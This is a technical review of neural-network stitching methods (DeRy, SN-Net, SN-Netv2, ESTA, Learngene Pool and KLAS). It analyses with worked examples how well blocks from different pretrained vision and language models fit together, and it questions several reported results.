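| P | 1, 2, 5, 8 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Q | 1, 4, 9, 14 | 28 | 1 |
| R | 2, 6, 16, 26 | 50 | 2 |

R as a whole is too large for a budget of 30 million weights and 5 billion FLOPs, but one of its blocks may still be usable. The hybrid P1–Q2–R3–P4 fits, with 29 million weights and 4 billion FLOPs, not counting the small stitching layers. P1–P2–Q3–R4 is excluded because it has 38 million weights.

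Finding the best of the remaining hybrids would normally require training them all, but DeRy ranks them with NASWOT, a score that needs no training. Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2021) devised it in *Neural Architecture Search without Training* to predict an untrained network's accuracy after training. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, each unit is either on or off for a given image, and the states of all the units form a string of ones and zeros. Two images with the same string go through the same linear calculation. A network that gives different images very different strings has a better chance of learning to distinguish them. Yang and colleagues build the strings from whether each feature is positive or negative.

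The score is computed from a table K with one row and one column per image. Each entry is the number of units on which two images agree. The score is the logarithm of K's determinant. The determinant is large when the images get very different strings and zero when two images get identical ones. For example, with two images and four units, the strings 1010 and 1001 agree on two units, so K has 4 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. The determinant is 4² − 2² = 12 and the score is 2.48. The strings 1010 and 1011 agree on three units, which gives a determinant of 4² − 3² = 7 and a score of 1.95, so the hybrid that produced the first pair ranks higher.

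DeRy computes the score for 500 random hybrids per budget, averaging over five batches of 32 images for each, and keeps the hybrid with the highest score. If the sets followed depth exactly, 30 models would allow up to 810,000 combinations before the budget excluded any, so a sample of 500 would cover less than 0.1% of them. The sample is likely to contain some good hybrids but unlikely to contain the best one.

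The score has several limitations as a measure of compatibility. It rises with the size of the network. The four-unit codes 1010 and 1001 score 2.48, while two eight-unit codes with the same proportion of agreement score 3.87. *DAS* (2022), a later refinement, separates this effect of size from the ability to distinguish inputs. According to *Training-free Neural Architecture Search for RNNs and Transformers* (2023), Mellor and colleagues found that the score predicted accuracy less well on ImageNet and among highly accurate networks. DeRy uses the score in both conditions.

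Yang and colleagues tested the score on ten pretrained models across eight tasks, and on a larger collection of models on ImageNet. Its rankings agreed well with the models' fine-tuned accuracy. Because those models were intact, the test doesn't show that the score can distinguish a hybrid whose blocks fit from one whose blocks don't. A mismatched block could give every image a different string and still produce activations that the next block can't use.

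### How independent are the models in the zoo?

The zoo has 21 architectures and 30 sets of weights, all from public libraries. The convolutional networks include ResNet, ResNeXt, RegNetY and MobileNetV3, and the transformers include ViT and Swin. Some architectures appear more than once with different training. The zoo includes ResNet-50s trained without labels by SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL, and a ViT-B trained to fill in missing parts of images.

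These models differ much more in design and objective than the members of the DeiT family do. They differ less in data, since most were trained on ImageNet images at some point. The exceptions were trained on chest X-rays or on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and none of them supplied a block to the hybrids that Yang and colleagues built for ImageNet. Those hybrids therefore belong in the middle of the scale of independence, with networks that share data but differ in design or objective.

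In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues combined models trained on different data. They joined the first two stages of a ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist to the last two stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned the hybrid on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. It reached 85.3% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the iNaturalist model and 84.7% for the ImageNet model. A hybrid of ResNet-50's first two stages and Swin-T's last two reached 85.8%, compared with 85.6% for Swin-T. All the weights could change in these runs, so the blocks may have adapted to each other a great deal.

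### Replacing the later stages of a ResNet-50

Yang and colleagues ran a better test of compatibility by keeping the borrowed blocks frozen. They replaced the third and fourth stages of an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a block from ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 or RegNetY-8GF, joined by one stitching layer. They trained only the stitching layer and a new final classifier, for 20 epochs.

Hybrids whose new block came from the matching stage reached at least 70% accuracy, even though the networks differed in architecture, random seed and training settings. Accuracy was much lower when the block came from another depth. An intact ResNet-50 that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 epochs reached 76.8%, so the hybrids with matching stages were at most about 7 points less accurate.

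In Alain and Bengio's probes, a linear classifier placed at the end of ResNet-50's second stage was right for only 24% of images. A stitching layer followed directly by a classifier is still only a linear classifier. This suggests that most of the rise from 24% to 70% came from the borrowed layers rather than the new classifier. Some of the rise might have come from adding any layers at all, even random ones, but the drop at mismatched depths is the best evidence that what the layers had learned mattered.

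The experiment also tested functional similarity as a predictor of accuracy. Among blocks from one network, the score ranked the hybrids correctly, but accuracy didn't rise in proportion to it. The score can help choose a block within a given network, but a particular value, such as 1.6, doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy.

### The complete hybrids, frozen and fully tuned

Hybrids built by the full method have four blocks and up to three joins. Yang and colleagues trained each hybrid on ImageNet both with the blocks frozen, so that only the stitching layers and a new classifier could change, and with every weight trainable.

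| Weights (millions) | FLOPs (billions) | Weights trained in the frozen run (millions) | Frozen, 100 epochs | Fully tuned, 100 epochs | Fully tuned, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 | 3.0 | 1.02 | 41.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| 24.9 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 60.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% |
| 40.4 | 6.4 | 3.92 | 72.0% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 80.7 | 13.3 | 1.27 | 78.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |

The paper's abstract describes the 78.6% as a result "without fine-tuning", but the stitching layers and classifier had been trained for 100 epochs. The 83.2% came from 300 epochs of full tuning. When both methods run for 100 epochs, full tuning adds 3.8 points rather than 4.6. More importantly, 78.6% is the best of four results. At 100 epochs, full tuning adds 9.3 points for the next hybrid down, 19.1 for the one below that and 35.7 for the smallest. The smallest hybrid's blocks hardly worked together as they were, but full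 tuning turned them into a reasonably accurate network.

Even the best frozen hybrid is less accurate than the models it came from. Swin-S reaches 82.8% with 8.5 billion FLOPs, while the frozen hybrid reaches 78.6% with 13.3 billion. After 300 epochs of full tuning, the hybrid scores 0.1 points more than Swin-B, the best intact model of that size in the comparison, and uses 12% fewer FLOPs. The smaller hybrids also nearly match or beat the best intact models of their size. But the comparison favours the hybrids, because the intact models started from random weights, whereas the hybrids' blocks had already been fully pretrained. Some of those blocks had also been trained on datasets much larger than ImageNet, including one of about a billion Instagram images.

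The number of joins hardly affects accuracy when all the weights can change. After 100 epochs, Yang and colleagues' hybrid in the second size class reached 79.6% with the models cut into four blocks, 79.7% with five and 79.8% with six. They don't report the same comparison for the frozen versions, which would be better evidence about compatibility.

### Why do the frozen results differ so much?

The blocks that DeRy chose for each hybrid suggest some explanations.

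| Frozen accuracy | Sources of the four blocks |
|---|---|
| 41.2% | RegNetY-16GF, MobileNetV3, RegNetY-800MF, RegNetY-1.6GF |
| 60.5% | ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50, ResNet-50, Swin-S |
| 72.0% | ResNet-50, RegNetY-3.2GF, ResNet-101, ResNet-50 |
| 78.6% | ResNeXt-50, Swin-S, Swin-S, Swin-B |

Nearly all of the best hybrid's 80.7 million weights come from Swin-S and Swin-B, two models from the same family, so it is much less of a mixture than the idea of reassembling unrelated models suggests. Its two Swin-S blocks are consecutive and together span the second to the twentieth of that network's 24 transformer blocks. The last nine transformer blocks of Swin-B follow. The only join between different designs comes after ResNeXt-50's first stage, near the input, where networks had been easiest to exchange in earlier stitching experiments. Yang and colleagues take the 78.6% as a sign that heterogeneous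 models are "largely graftable", but it is better evidence that Swin-S and Swin-B fit together behind an early convolutional stage.

The 60.5% hybrid switches from convolutional to transformer blocks late in the network, while the 72.0% hybrid is entirely convolutional and takes its last two blocks from ResNets. The smallest hybrid has the worst result of the four even though its last two blocks both come from RegNetY models, so keeping late joins within a family doesn't consistently give better results.

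Size may also matter, since frozen accuracy rises with the number of weights in all four cases. Larger blocks plausibly do better because they come from more accurate models and because they are wider, so less information is lost at a join. Where MobileNetV3 enters the smallest hybrid, a single linear map has to compress all the network's information about a grid position into about 40 numbers. Pan and colleagues suspected that similar narrowing made SN-Net's large-to-small hybrids erratic.

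The number of trained weights explains less of the difference in accuracy. The best hybrid trained 1.27 million weights, fewer than either of the two in the middle. Its classifier used 1.02 million of them, since Swin-B passes it 1,024 numbers and the task has 1,000 categories, which left about 0.25 million for the stitching layers. The 72.0% hybrid passes 2,048 numbers to its classifier, so the classifier takes 2.05 million weights and the stitching layers about 1.9 million. Its stitching layers had over seven times as many weights as the best hybrid's, but it was 6.6 points less accurate.

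We can't separate these explanations with four hybrids, because block type, size, width and the quality of the parent models all change together. It would help to compare several frozen hybrids trained at the same budget, some built from a single family and some from several.

Later work by another group found a smaller gap between frozen and fully trained hybrids, but under easier conditions. *Differentiable Neural Network for Assembling Blocks* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) criticised DeRy for needing full training and presented a system that trains only the stitching layers of the final hybrid. Its hybrids averaged 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.7% after full training, and 81.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 83.2%. However, some of the available blocks came from ResNet-50s already trained on these two datasets. The stitching layers were also 3 × 3 convolutions, much larger than DeRy's.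 On CIFAR-100, training adjusted between 3.4 and 17.3 million weights per hybrid, enough to learn a good part of the task.

### Did the pretrained weights matter?

DeRy chooses both an architecture and a set of weights, so a good result could come from the architecture alone. To check this, Yang and colleagues trained the same architecture from random weights. They report that it performed substantially worse than the hybrid that kept its pretrained blocks.

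The pretrained weights therefore contributed to the result, which makes DeRy useful to somebody who wants a good model after a short training run. After 100 epochs, the hybrid with 24.9 million weights reached 79.6%, while a Swin-T trained from scratch for as long reached 78.3%. But the control doesn't measure how well the blocks matched before full tuning. Comparing the hybrid with an intact pretrained model given the same extra training would show whether combining blocks improves on training one good model for longer.

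### Do the sets capture functional equivalence?

Yang and colleagues tested the two stages of DeRy by replacing each with a cruder method. To replace the sets, they cut the models at random and let the blocks appear in any order. To replace the score, they trained 25 random hybrids and measured their accuracy directly. All four versions used the budget of the 72.0% hybrid and kept the blocks frozen for 100 epochs.

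| How DeRy cut and grouped the models | How it chose the hybrid | Accuracy | Search cost (GPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By functional similarity | NASWOT score | 72.0% | 0.23 |
| At random, blocks in any order | NASWOT score | 70.5% | 1.48 |
| By functional similarity | Training 25 hybrids | 73.5% | 135 |
| At random, blocks in any order | Training 25 hybrids | 72.2% | 135 |

Selecting a hybrid by its NASWOT score gives accuracy 1.5 points lower than training 25 hybrids, but takes far less computation. Yang and colleagues put the saving at a factor of 10,000. The table gives a factor of about 590, but it compares training 25 hybrids with scoring 500. Training all 500 at the same rate would take 2,700 GPU days, about 12,000 times as long as scoring them. Neither figure includes the time needed to compute the similarities between layers.

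The sets add 1.5 points when the hybrid is chosen by score and 1.3 points when it is chosen after training the candidates. These are small gains for the part of the method that decides which blocks are interchangeable. Random cuts with blocks in any order, followed by a choice among 25 trained hybrids, did as well as the full method. Each row reports only one result, so a difference of this size could also be partly due to chance.

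This seems to contradict the replacement experiment, where a block from the wrong depth did serious harm. Both results would make sense if the search found a hybrid with its blocks in the right order. If each random hybrid had one block from each depth, about one in 24 would have them in the right order, or roughly 21 out of 500. The paper doesn't report which blocks the 70.5% hybrid contained. They may have been in the right order by luck, or because the score favoured such hybrids. Training the stitching layers for 100 epochs may also have made up for a poor match, since the replacement experiment allowed only 20.

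The main results give a stronger reason to doubt that blocks in the same set are equivalent. All four frozen hybrids followed the rule of one block per set, and their accuracy ranged from 41.2% to 78.6%. If the blocks in a set did the same job, swapping one for another should have changed the accuracy by no more than the difference in quality between their parent models. The intact models in the smallest size class reach 70.6% to 76.3%, so weaker parents can't account for 41.2%.

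The sets seem to capture a rough correspondence in depth, which is a real finding about networks of such different designs. It is unclear whether DeRy needs CKA to find this correspondence. The ablation replaced the similarity-based cuts and the depth order together, so we can't tell which of them accounted for the 1.5-point difference. A simpler method would cut every model into four equal parts and keep the parts in order. If its hybrids also reached about 72%, that would mean the functional similarity score added nothing beyond depth.

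## What changes when stitched models are adapted to new tasks?

SN-Net's joint training used ImageNet, the same images its anchors had learned from. Many users need a network for a different task, and many large anchors come from companies that trained them on datasets too large for outsiders to reuse. Adapting a stitched network to a new task is a harder test of compatibility, because the borrowed blocks have to change to suit the task and still fit one another. Pan and colleagues built SN-Netv2 for this purpose and had to fix three parts of SN-Net: the direction of the joins, the sampling of hybrids and the training of the stitching layers.

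### Joining in both directions

Many of SN-Netv2's experiments join DeiT3-S to DeiT3-L, the small and large models from a later version of DeiT. SN-Net requires every hybrid to start in the smaller anchor. Under that rule, a few hybrids of this pair did worse on ImageNet than DeiT3-S alone, despite using more computation. SN-Netv2 therefore also allows hybrids that start in the larger anchor, and hybrids that leave one anchor and return to it, such as one that starts in DeiT3-S, passes through a few blocks of DeiT3-L and returns to DeiT3-S. This raises the number of networks from 13 to 134.

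Large-to-small stitching became reliable only for some hybrids. Pan and colleagues compared the two directions on ImageNet before any joint training, using only least-squares maps at the joins. Large-to-small hybrids did better than small-to-large ones at low computing budgets and worse at high ones. Training left this pattern largely unchanged.

The depth of the join explains this better than its direction. A hybrid joined near the input takes only its first few blocks from one anchor, so a large-to-small hybrid of this kind needs little compute and a small-to-large one needs a lot. Pan and colleagues assume that blocks near the input compute general low-level features, and compressing the large anchor's activations into fewer dimensions evidently does little harm there. Large-to-small joins deep in the network were still the weaker choice, and in 2026 Sanyal and colleagues continued to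 join only small to large, citing SN-Net's original results.

### Sampling by computing budget

When each training step picks one of 134 networks at random, each intact anchor is trained in only one step in 134. As a result, DeiT3-S lost 17.2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. SN-Netv2 instead picks one of 13 computing budget intervals, then a network within that interval. Few networks are as small as DeiT3-S or as large as DeiT3-L, so each anchor is trained in about one step in 13. DeiT3-S then lost less accuracy, which supports the earlier explanation that DeiT-Ti lost accuracy in SN-Net because too few training steps ran it on its own.

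### Small corrections to the stitching layers

SN-Net starts each stitching layer from a least-squares map M and then trains all of its weights. SN-Netv2 freezes M and trains only a correction to it:

output = X(M + BA)

Here X is the source's activations, B is a tall, narrow matrix, and A is a short, wide one. This low-rank correction is known as LoRA. Its rank r is the number of columns in B, and it can change the map along at most r directions. For a map from 384 features to 768, a rank-16 correction has 16 × (384 + 768) = 18,432 weights, about 6% as many as the full map.

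The small correction worked about as well as training the whole map on ImageNet, and better on new tasks. Without it, the curve of accuracy against computation on new tasks was very unstable for hybrids of DeiT3-B and DeiT3-L. Pan and colleagues suggest that on ImageNet the anchors' activations hardly need to change, so a stitching layer can learn to connect them while they stay nearly the same. On a new task, both anchors change while the layer is learning, and several hybrids share each layer.

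SN-Netv2 fine-tunes every weight in the anchors, so the blocks can adapt to a nearly fixed map. A map that barely changes therefore does not by itself show that the blocks already fitted together almost perfectly.

### Segmentation, depth and detection

ADE20K and COCO-Stuff-10K are segmentation datasets, where a network must assign a category to every pixel. The usual score, mIoU, divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a category by their combined area, then averages over categories. The table gives ADE20K scores as Pan and colleagues added their three changes one at a time. The last row gives the scores of DeiT3-S, DeiT3-B and DeiT3-L, each fine-tuned alone. DeiT3-B takes 108 billion FLOPs, slightly below the figure in its column heading.

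| FLOPs (billions) | 34 | 116 | 198 | 280 | 363 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN-Net | 40.4 | 44.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 | 51.6 |
| + joins in both directions | 42.8 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 50.5 |
| + sampling by budget | 43.7 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| + low-rank corrections (SN-Netv2) | 45.6 | 47.7 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 51.4 |
| Intact model trained alone | 45.5 | 48.6 | – | – | 52.3 |

The changes in SN-Netv2 raised the smallest network's score by 5.2 points, level with DeiT3-S trained alone, but from 253 billion FLOPs upwards the original SN-Net scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher than SN-Netv2. DeiT3-B trained alone also scored 0.9 points higher than the stitched network of nearly the same size, so stitching the small and large models didn't fully replace the medium one.

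Stitching saves training time. One SN-Netv2 run on ADE20K took 120 GPU hours, compared with 249 for training DeiT3-S and DeiT3-L separately. On COCO-Stuff-10K it took 60 hours instead of 130, and its scores ranged from 40.1 to 48.2, slightly above the separate models' 39.6 and 47.8. On NYUv2, where the task is to estimate the distance to each point in a room, Pan and colleagues report results close to those of the separate models and a better overall curve than SN-Net's.

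SN-Netv2 did less well at object detection on the COCO dataset. At the size of DeiT3-S, it reached an average precision of 42.9, compared with 46.6 for DeiT3-S trained alone. At the size of DeiT3-L, the gap was only 0.7. The detector's decoder, the part that turns the anchors' activations into boxes around objects, is 27 times as large as the one used for segmentation. Pan and colleagues suspect that it is harder to make hundreds of networks work with such a large shared decoder.

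### Interference between hybrids

When Pan and colleagues trained SN-Net on ImageNet, they saw no significant interference between hybrids that share weights. *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports more interference on new tasks.

Researchers measured the conflict between hybrids by comparing their gradients, which give the direction in which training would move the shared weights for each hybrid. Suppose two hybrids share two weights. The first hybrid's error falls fastest if the weights move in the direction (1, 0), and the second's if they move in the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The angle between these directions is 127°, so a step of length 1 for the first hybrid moves the weights 0.6 the wrong way for the second. Whenever the angle is above 90°, a small step in the best direction for one hybrid increases the other's error.

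He and colleagues compared 32 hybrids of ViT-Ti and ViT-S, two sizes of a standard vision transformer, after 600 training steps. The angles were generally larger when the hybrids were learning to identify car models, or bird species in two other datasets, than when they trained on ImageNet. This conflict limits how many hybrids one set of weights can serve at once. It doesn't show that the blocks had stopped fitting together, because each hybrid might have adapted well with its own copy of the weights.

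### Shared updates and separate biases

The remedy from He and colleagues, a system called ESTA, keeps the anchors' original weights frozen and adds low-rank updates to their self-attention layers, which move information between tokens. All hybrids share these updates. Each hybrid also gets its own bias terms, which are constants added to a layer's output:

output = WX + b + bₛ

All hybrids that use the layer share its weights W and bias b, but only hybrid s uses bₛ. A bias can shift the layer's activations to suit the blocks that follow, but it can't change how the layer mixes its inputs.

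The separate biases add 1.4 million trainable weights. When He and colleagues used the same number of weights to enlarge the shared updates instead, accuracy was lower, so the benefit came from having some separate weights for each hybrid. Giving every hybrid its own complete set of low-rank updates was also worse. Each set would have been trained only when its hybrid was selected, which may be why sharing most of the update worked better.

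ESTA also changes the order of training. The straightforward way to use SN-Net on a new task is to fine-tune each anchor separately and then stitch the results. With three anchors, that took 300 epochs, plus 100 for the hybrids. ESTA adapts and stitches at the same time, in 100 epochs, and was more accurate on five fine-grained recognition tasks. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the separately tuned anchors overfitting the small datasets. The hybrids trained the longer way had a lower error on their training images throughout, but their test accuracy barely improved after epoch 50. This fits overfitting better than the possibility that separate fine-tuning had moved the anchors' representations apart, because badly fitting blocks would probably have raised the training error.

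He and colleagues tested 25 image recognition tasks with hybrids of ViT-Ti, ViT-S and ViT-B. The table gives their accuracy at three sizes.

| Task | 2–3 billion FLOPs | 8–9 billion | 17.6–17.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 82.0% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| Bird species (CUB-200-2011) | 81.3% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Dog breeds | 76.2% | 82.2% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.6% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| 19 varied tasks, averaged (VTAB-1k) | 67.3% | 73.3% | 75.1% |

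He and colleagues report that these results are well ahead of SN-Net's. ESTA needed 5.0 GPU hours instead of 19.3, and trained 4.6 million weights instead of 124.2 million. Interference accounts for only part of the difference in accuracy. Replacing full fine-tuning with low-rank updates brought solid gains by itself, probably because a network with fewer trainable weights is less likely to overfit the VTAB-1k tasks, which have only 800 training images each.

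### A stitched chatbot

Haoyu He and colleagues also stitched LLaMA-7B to LLaMA-13B, two language models from the same family, and trained 40 hybrids for 10 epochs on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers. They scored each model's answers relative to those of LLaMA-7B adapted alone with low-rank updates, whose score was set at 100%. LLaMA-13B adapted alone scored 123%.

| Weights (billions) | 6.9 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
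|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality | 113% | 114% | 115% | 120% | 123% |

All the hybrids score between the two intact models, so the joins evidently didn't break the network's ability to produce sensible text. But the scores hardly depend on size over most of the range. Going from 6.9 to 11.5 billion weights added two points, while the smallest hybrid scored 13 points more than LLaMA-7B with only about 0.2 billion more weights. So few borrowed weights are unlikely to account for such a jump. ESTA's standard practice of training each hybrid partly on the largest anchor's answers may have contributed. The joins were also placed by a simple layer-counting rule, which Sanyal and colleagues later improved on for newer Llama models.

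### Blocks made to fit

SN-Net and DeRy look for compatibility between existing blocks. In *Building Variable-sized Models via Learngene Pool*, Shi, Xia and colleagues (2023) instead made new blocks from one large model so that the blocks would share an origin and be more likely to fit together.

They started with DeiT-B and trained two smaller models to imitate it. Both had six blocks instead of twelve, one at DeiT-B's full width of 768 and the other at 192. Besides learning the correct labels, each model learned to reproduce DeiT-B's final answers and some of its internal activations. For the narrow model, blocks 2, 4 and 6 had to match DeiT-B's blocks 4, 8 and 12. Since the widths differ, a trainable matrix W converted DeiT-B's activations first, and training reduced the squared difference between the two sides:

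error = mean of (B_large W − B_small)²

B_large and B_small are the activations of the matched blocks. The twelve blocks of the two small models then formed the Learngene Pool. Hybrids start with narrow blocks and finish with wide ones, so their stitching layers must convert narrow activations to wide ones. These layers are initialized with the average of the three learned matrices, but each learned matrix W converts wide activations to narrow ones. Shi and colleagues give the averaged matrix the reversed dimensions without explaining how they reversed it, and transposing a matrix doesn't usually undo what it does.

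After 50 epochs of joint fine-tuning with DeiT-B as a teacher, the learned starting maps were better than least-squares maps by only 0.05 to 1.9 points. Without the teacher, least-squares maps did much worse.

Shi and colleagues compared the pool with an SN-Net of the same storage size, about 48 million weights.

| Narrow + wide blocks | FLOPs (billions) | SN-Net | Learngene Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
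| 6 + 0 | 0.6 | 54.4% | 57.0% |
| 5 + 1 | 2.0 | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 + 3 | 4.7 | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| 1 + 5 | 7.4 | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| 0 + 6 | 8.9 | 68.0% | 75.1% |

The largest gap, 7.1 points, is in the last row, where there is no join. Much of the pool's advantage therefore comes from better blocks rather than blocks that fit together better. A larger pool of 18 blocks gave a similar result, with 77.4% against 69.1% for its intact wide model.

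Designing the models to be compatible didn't prevent interference either. The wide six-block model's score dropped from 78.8% after imitating DeiT-B to 75.1% after joint training with the hybrids, whereas DeiT-B's score didn't drop in SN-Net. One possible reason is that the wide model had to match DeiT-B's activations only at its last block, so nothing directly tied its earlier blocks to those of the narrow model.

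The pool's main advantage is storage. It takes 60% less space than the full DeiT version of SN-Net and can produce a network with 3 million weights, about half the size of DeiT-Ti. For a given amount of computation, the original SN-Net is far more accurate. Its hybrid of six DeiT-Ti and six DeiT-S blocks reached 76.5% accuracy with 2.9 billion FLOPs, while the pool needed 3.4 billion to reach 70.0%.

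### How much of each hybrid was retrained?

SN-Netv2 and ESTA show that hybrids can be adapted to new tasks, at least when their anchors come from one family. Shi and colleagues tested their Learngene Pool only on ImageNet. All three methods changed the borrowed blocks during joint training. SN-Netv2 and the Learngene Pool fine-tuned them in full, while ESTA applied low-rank updates to their self-attention layers and froze their feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. *ReStNet* (2025), a later system for small devices, instead freezes the borrowed blocks on both sides of the join and trains only the stitching layer.

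Of the three methods, ESTA gives the best evidence of compatibility, because it kept most of the original weights and trained less than 4% as many weights as SN-Net did. However, its updates could still alter every self-attention layer, and the corrections to its stitching layers had fairly high rank, a quarter of the source's width. He and colleagues say the least-squares maps already worked impressively on the new tasks before training, but they give no accuracy figures for hybrids at that stage.

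## Can we predict which blocks will fit together?

Two models with twelve blocks each allow 144 joins in one direction, and training a hybrid for every one would take far more compute than stitching saves. If compatibility is a property of two networks, an engineer should be able to measure it before joining them. SN-Net chose its joins by depth, and DeRy grouped blocks by CKA. Later results for CKA are mixed. In the KLAS tests, it hardly predicted which hybrids would do well, but ReStNet relies on it and reports success.

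### CKA can fall while a hybrid improves

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined pairs of networks at the same layer in both. The networks in each pair had the same design but different random starting weights. The researchers initialized the stitching layer as a least-squares map, then trained it on the hybrid's final answers while keeping both networks frozen. During training, they tracked the CKA between the stitching layer's output and the target network's own activations at that point. In a ten-layer convolutional network, CKA fell while the hybrid's answers improved.

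A network can work well on activations whose CKA similarity to its own is fairly low. In a self-stitch control, Csiszárik and colleagues put a stitching layer into a single ResNet, initialized it to leave activations unchanged, and trained it to lower CKA while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA dropped below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy, whereas it had averaged 0.92 in hybrids of two separately trained ResNets.

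A high CKA score doesn't guarantee that two blocks will work together, because rotating the activations leaves the score unchanged but can make them useless to the next layer. This matters less when CKA is measured before the blocks are joined, since a stitching layer can undo a rotation.

These experiments don't settle whether CKA can help to choose which blocks to join. Csiszárik and colleagues measured it after the stitching layer and only between corresponding layers, whereas an engineer has to compare many pairs of blocks before any stitching layer exists. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some connection, because *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that kernel alignment, which CKA computes on centred data, can be used to bound a stitched model's error. Such a bound is compatible with the ResNet result because it limits the error when well-aligned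 networks are stitched, but doesn't rule out that poorly aligned ones can also work well together.

### How KLAS scores a join

KLAS compares what two blocks would predict, instead of comparing their activations directly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a linear probe after every block of each anchor and train the probes on labelled images, with the anchor frozen.
2. Run held-out images through the anchors. Each probe gives a probability for every category.
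3. For each pair of blocks, measure how far the source's probabilities are from the target's.
4. Divide this distance by the amount that the target's next block changes the target's own probabilities.

The probes take little compute to train because all the probes in an anchor train together. Sanyal and colleagues trained the 24 probes in Swin-B in a quarter of a GPU day.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same categories, it is

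D(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ)

where the sum runs over the categories. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. With Sᵢ for the source's probabilities after block i and Tⱼ for the target's after block j, and with both divergences averaged over the images, the stitch score is

score(i, j) = D(Sᵢ ‖ Tⱼ) / D(Tⱼ ‖ Tⱼ₊₁)

Lower scores are better. The numerator estimates how much work the stitching layer would have to do. The denominator concerns block j + 1, the first target block the hybrid would run. Sanyal and colleagues reason that a block that normally changes its input a lot can also absorb a mismatch.

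Here is one score worked out with invented probabilities for a single image and three categories:

| Probe | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, after block i | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target, after block j | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Target, after block j + 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The distance between source and target is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.1094 + 0 − 0.0693 = 0.0401

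The change made by the target's next block is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = −0.2350 + 0.3296 + 0.1386 = 0.2332

The score is 0.0401 / 0.2332 = 0.17.

For a join near the input, where the probes barely separate the categories, the three rows might be (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.38, 0.33, 0.29). The distance between source and target is only 0.0012, about a thirtieth of the previous one. But the next block also changes the probabilities little, by 0.0048, so the score is 0.25 and the join ranks lower. The two early blocks have similar probabilities mainly because both are close to chance.

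This may explain why the divergence alone is a poor guide. When Sanyal and colleagues took the joins with the lowest divergence, the hybrids did worse than SN-Net's on both DeiT and Swin. KLAS instead divides the divergence by the change in the next block. It also sorts the candidate joins into buckets by FLOPs (20 for Swin) and keeps the joins in each bucket whose scores are within 5% of the lowest. The comparison doesn't separate these two changes, so it is unclear whether the division helps. A block that changes its input strongly might amplify a mismatch instead of absorbing it.

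### Neighbouring or distant anchors

Before scoring blocks, KLAS chooses which anchors to join by comparing their final predictions. SN-Net joins only anchors of neighbouring sizes. Sanyal and colleagues tested that rule by also joining the smallest model directly to the largest and fine-tuning for the same 50 epochs. The table gives the divergence between the anchors' last blocks, in ten-thousandths.

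| Anchors | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest and middle | 4.12 | 27.0 |
| Middle and largest | 2.48 | 46.3 |
| Smallest and largest | 5.62 | 2.38 |

The results agree with these figures. The smallest and largest DeiT models differ most, and hybrids of neighbouring sizes did better than hybrids of those two. In Swin, the smallest and largest models differ least, and their hybrids were up to 0.9 percentage points more accurate than hybrids of neighbours at equal compute. Similar size is therefore not a reliable sign of compatibility, even within a family.

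The prediction succeeds in both families, but two families are a small test. In Swin, the middle model's predictions are far from those of both the others. This may be peculiar to the Swin-S that Sanyal and colleagues used, and training a second Swin-S from another seed would show whether it is. Choosing anchors also still takes judgement. In DeiT, picking only the pair with the lowest divergence would leave out DeiT-Ti and every hybrid smaller than DeiT-S.

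Part of the 0.9 points may come from the training schedule. Going through the middle model gives 38 Swin hybrids, and the direct route probably gives fewer. If so, each direct hybrid got a larger share of the same 50 epochs.

### Did KLAS choose better blocks?

Sanyal and colleagues then tested whether several measures could automatically find the good joins between Swin-Ti and Swin-B. The table shows the share of those joins that each method found, and the area under the curve of accuracy against compute when the method chose the joins for Swin.

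| Method | Good joins found | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| KLAS | 88.9% | 0.895 |
| SN-Net's rule | 61.1% | 0.835 |
| Error of the least-squares map | 33.3% | 0.764 |
| Squared difference between activations | 27.8% | 0.756 |
| Cross-entropy of the source's probe | 22.2% | 0.802 |
| CKA | 5.5% | 0.812 |

The percentages are all multiples of one eighteenth, so there were probably 18 good joins, of which KLAS found 16 and CKA found one. The joins counted as good were those that SN-Net's block rule gives for Swin-Ti and Swin-B, which had done well as a set after fine-tuning. Nobody had searched all the possible joins to check that these were the best, so a high overlap shows only that KLAS agrees with a successful rule of thumb.

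The overlap also predicts the final result poorly. Of the four alternative measures, CKA found the fewest good joins but gave the largest area. Either many other joins work nearly as well as the 18, or fine-tuning makes up for bad choices.

Some of the alternatives were also weak. As defined in the paper, the cross-entropy measure uses only the source's predictions and the correct labels, so it can't detect whether the target matches. The squared difference compares activations number by number, although the order of features is arbitrary in separately trained networks. Sanyal and colleagues don't say whether these measures also used KLAS's buckets and its division by the next block's change. Without the buckets and the division, even KL divergence did worse than SN-Net's rule.

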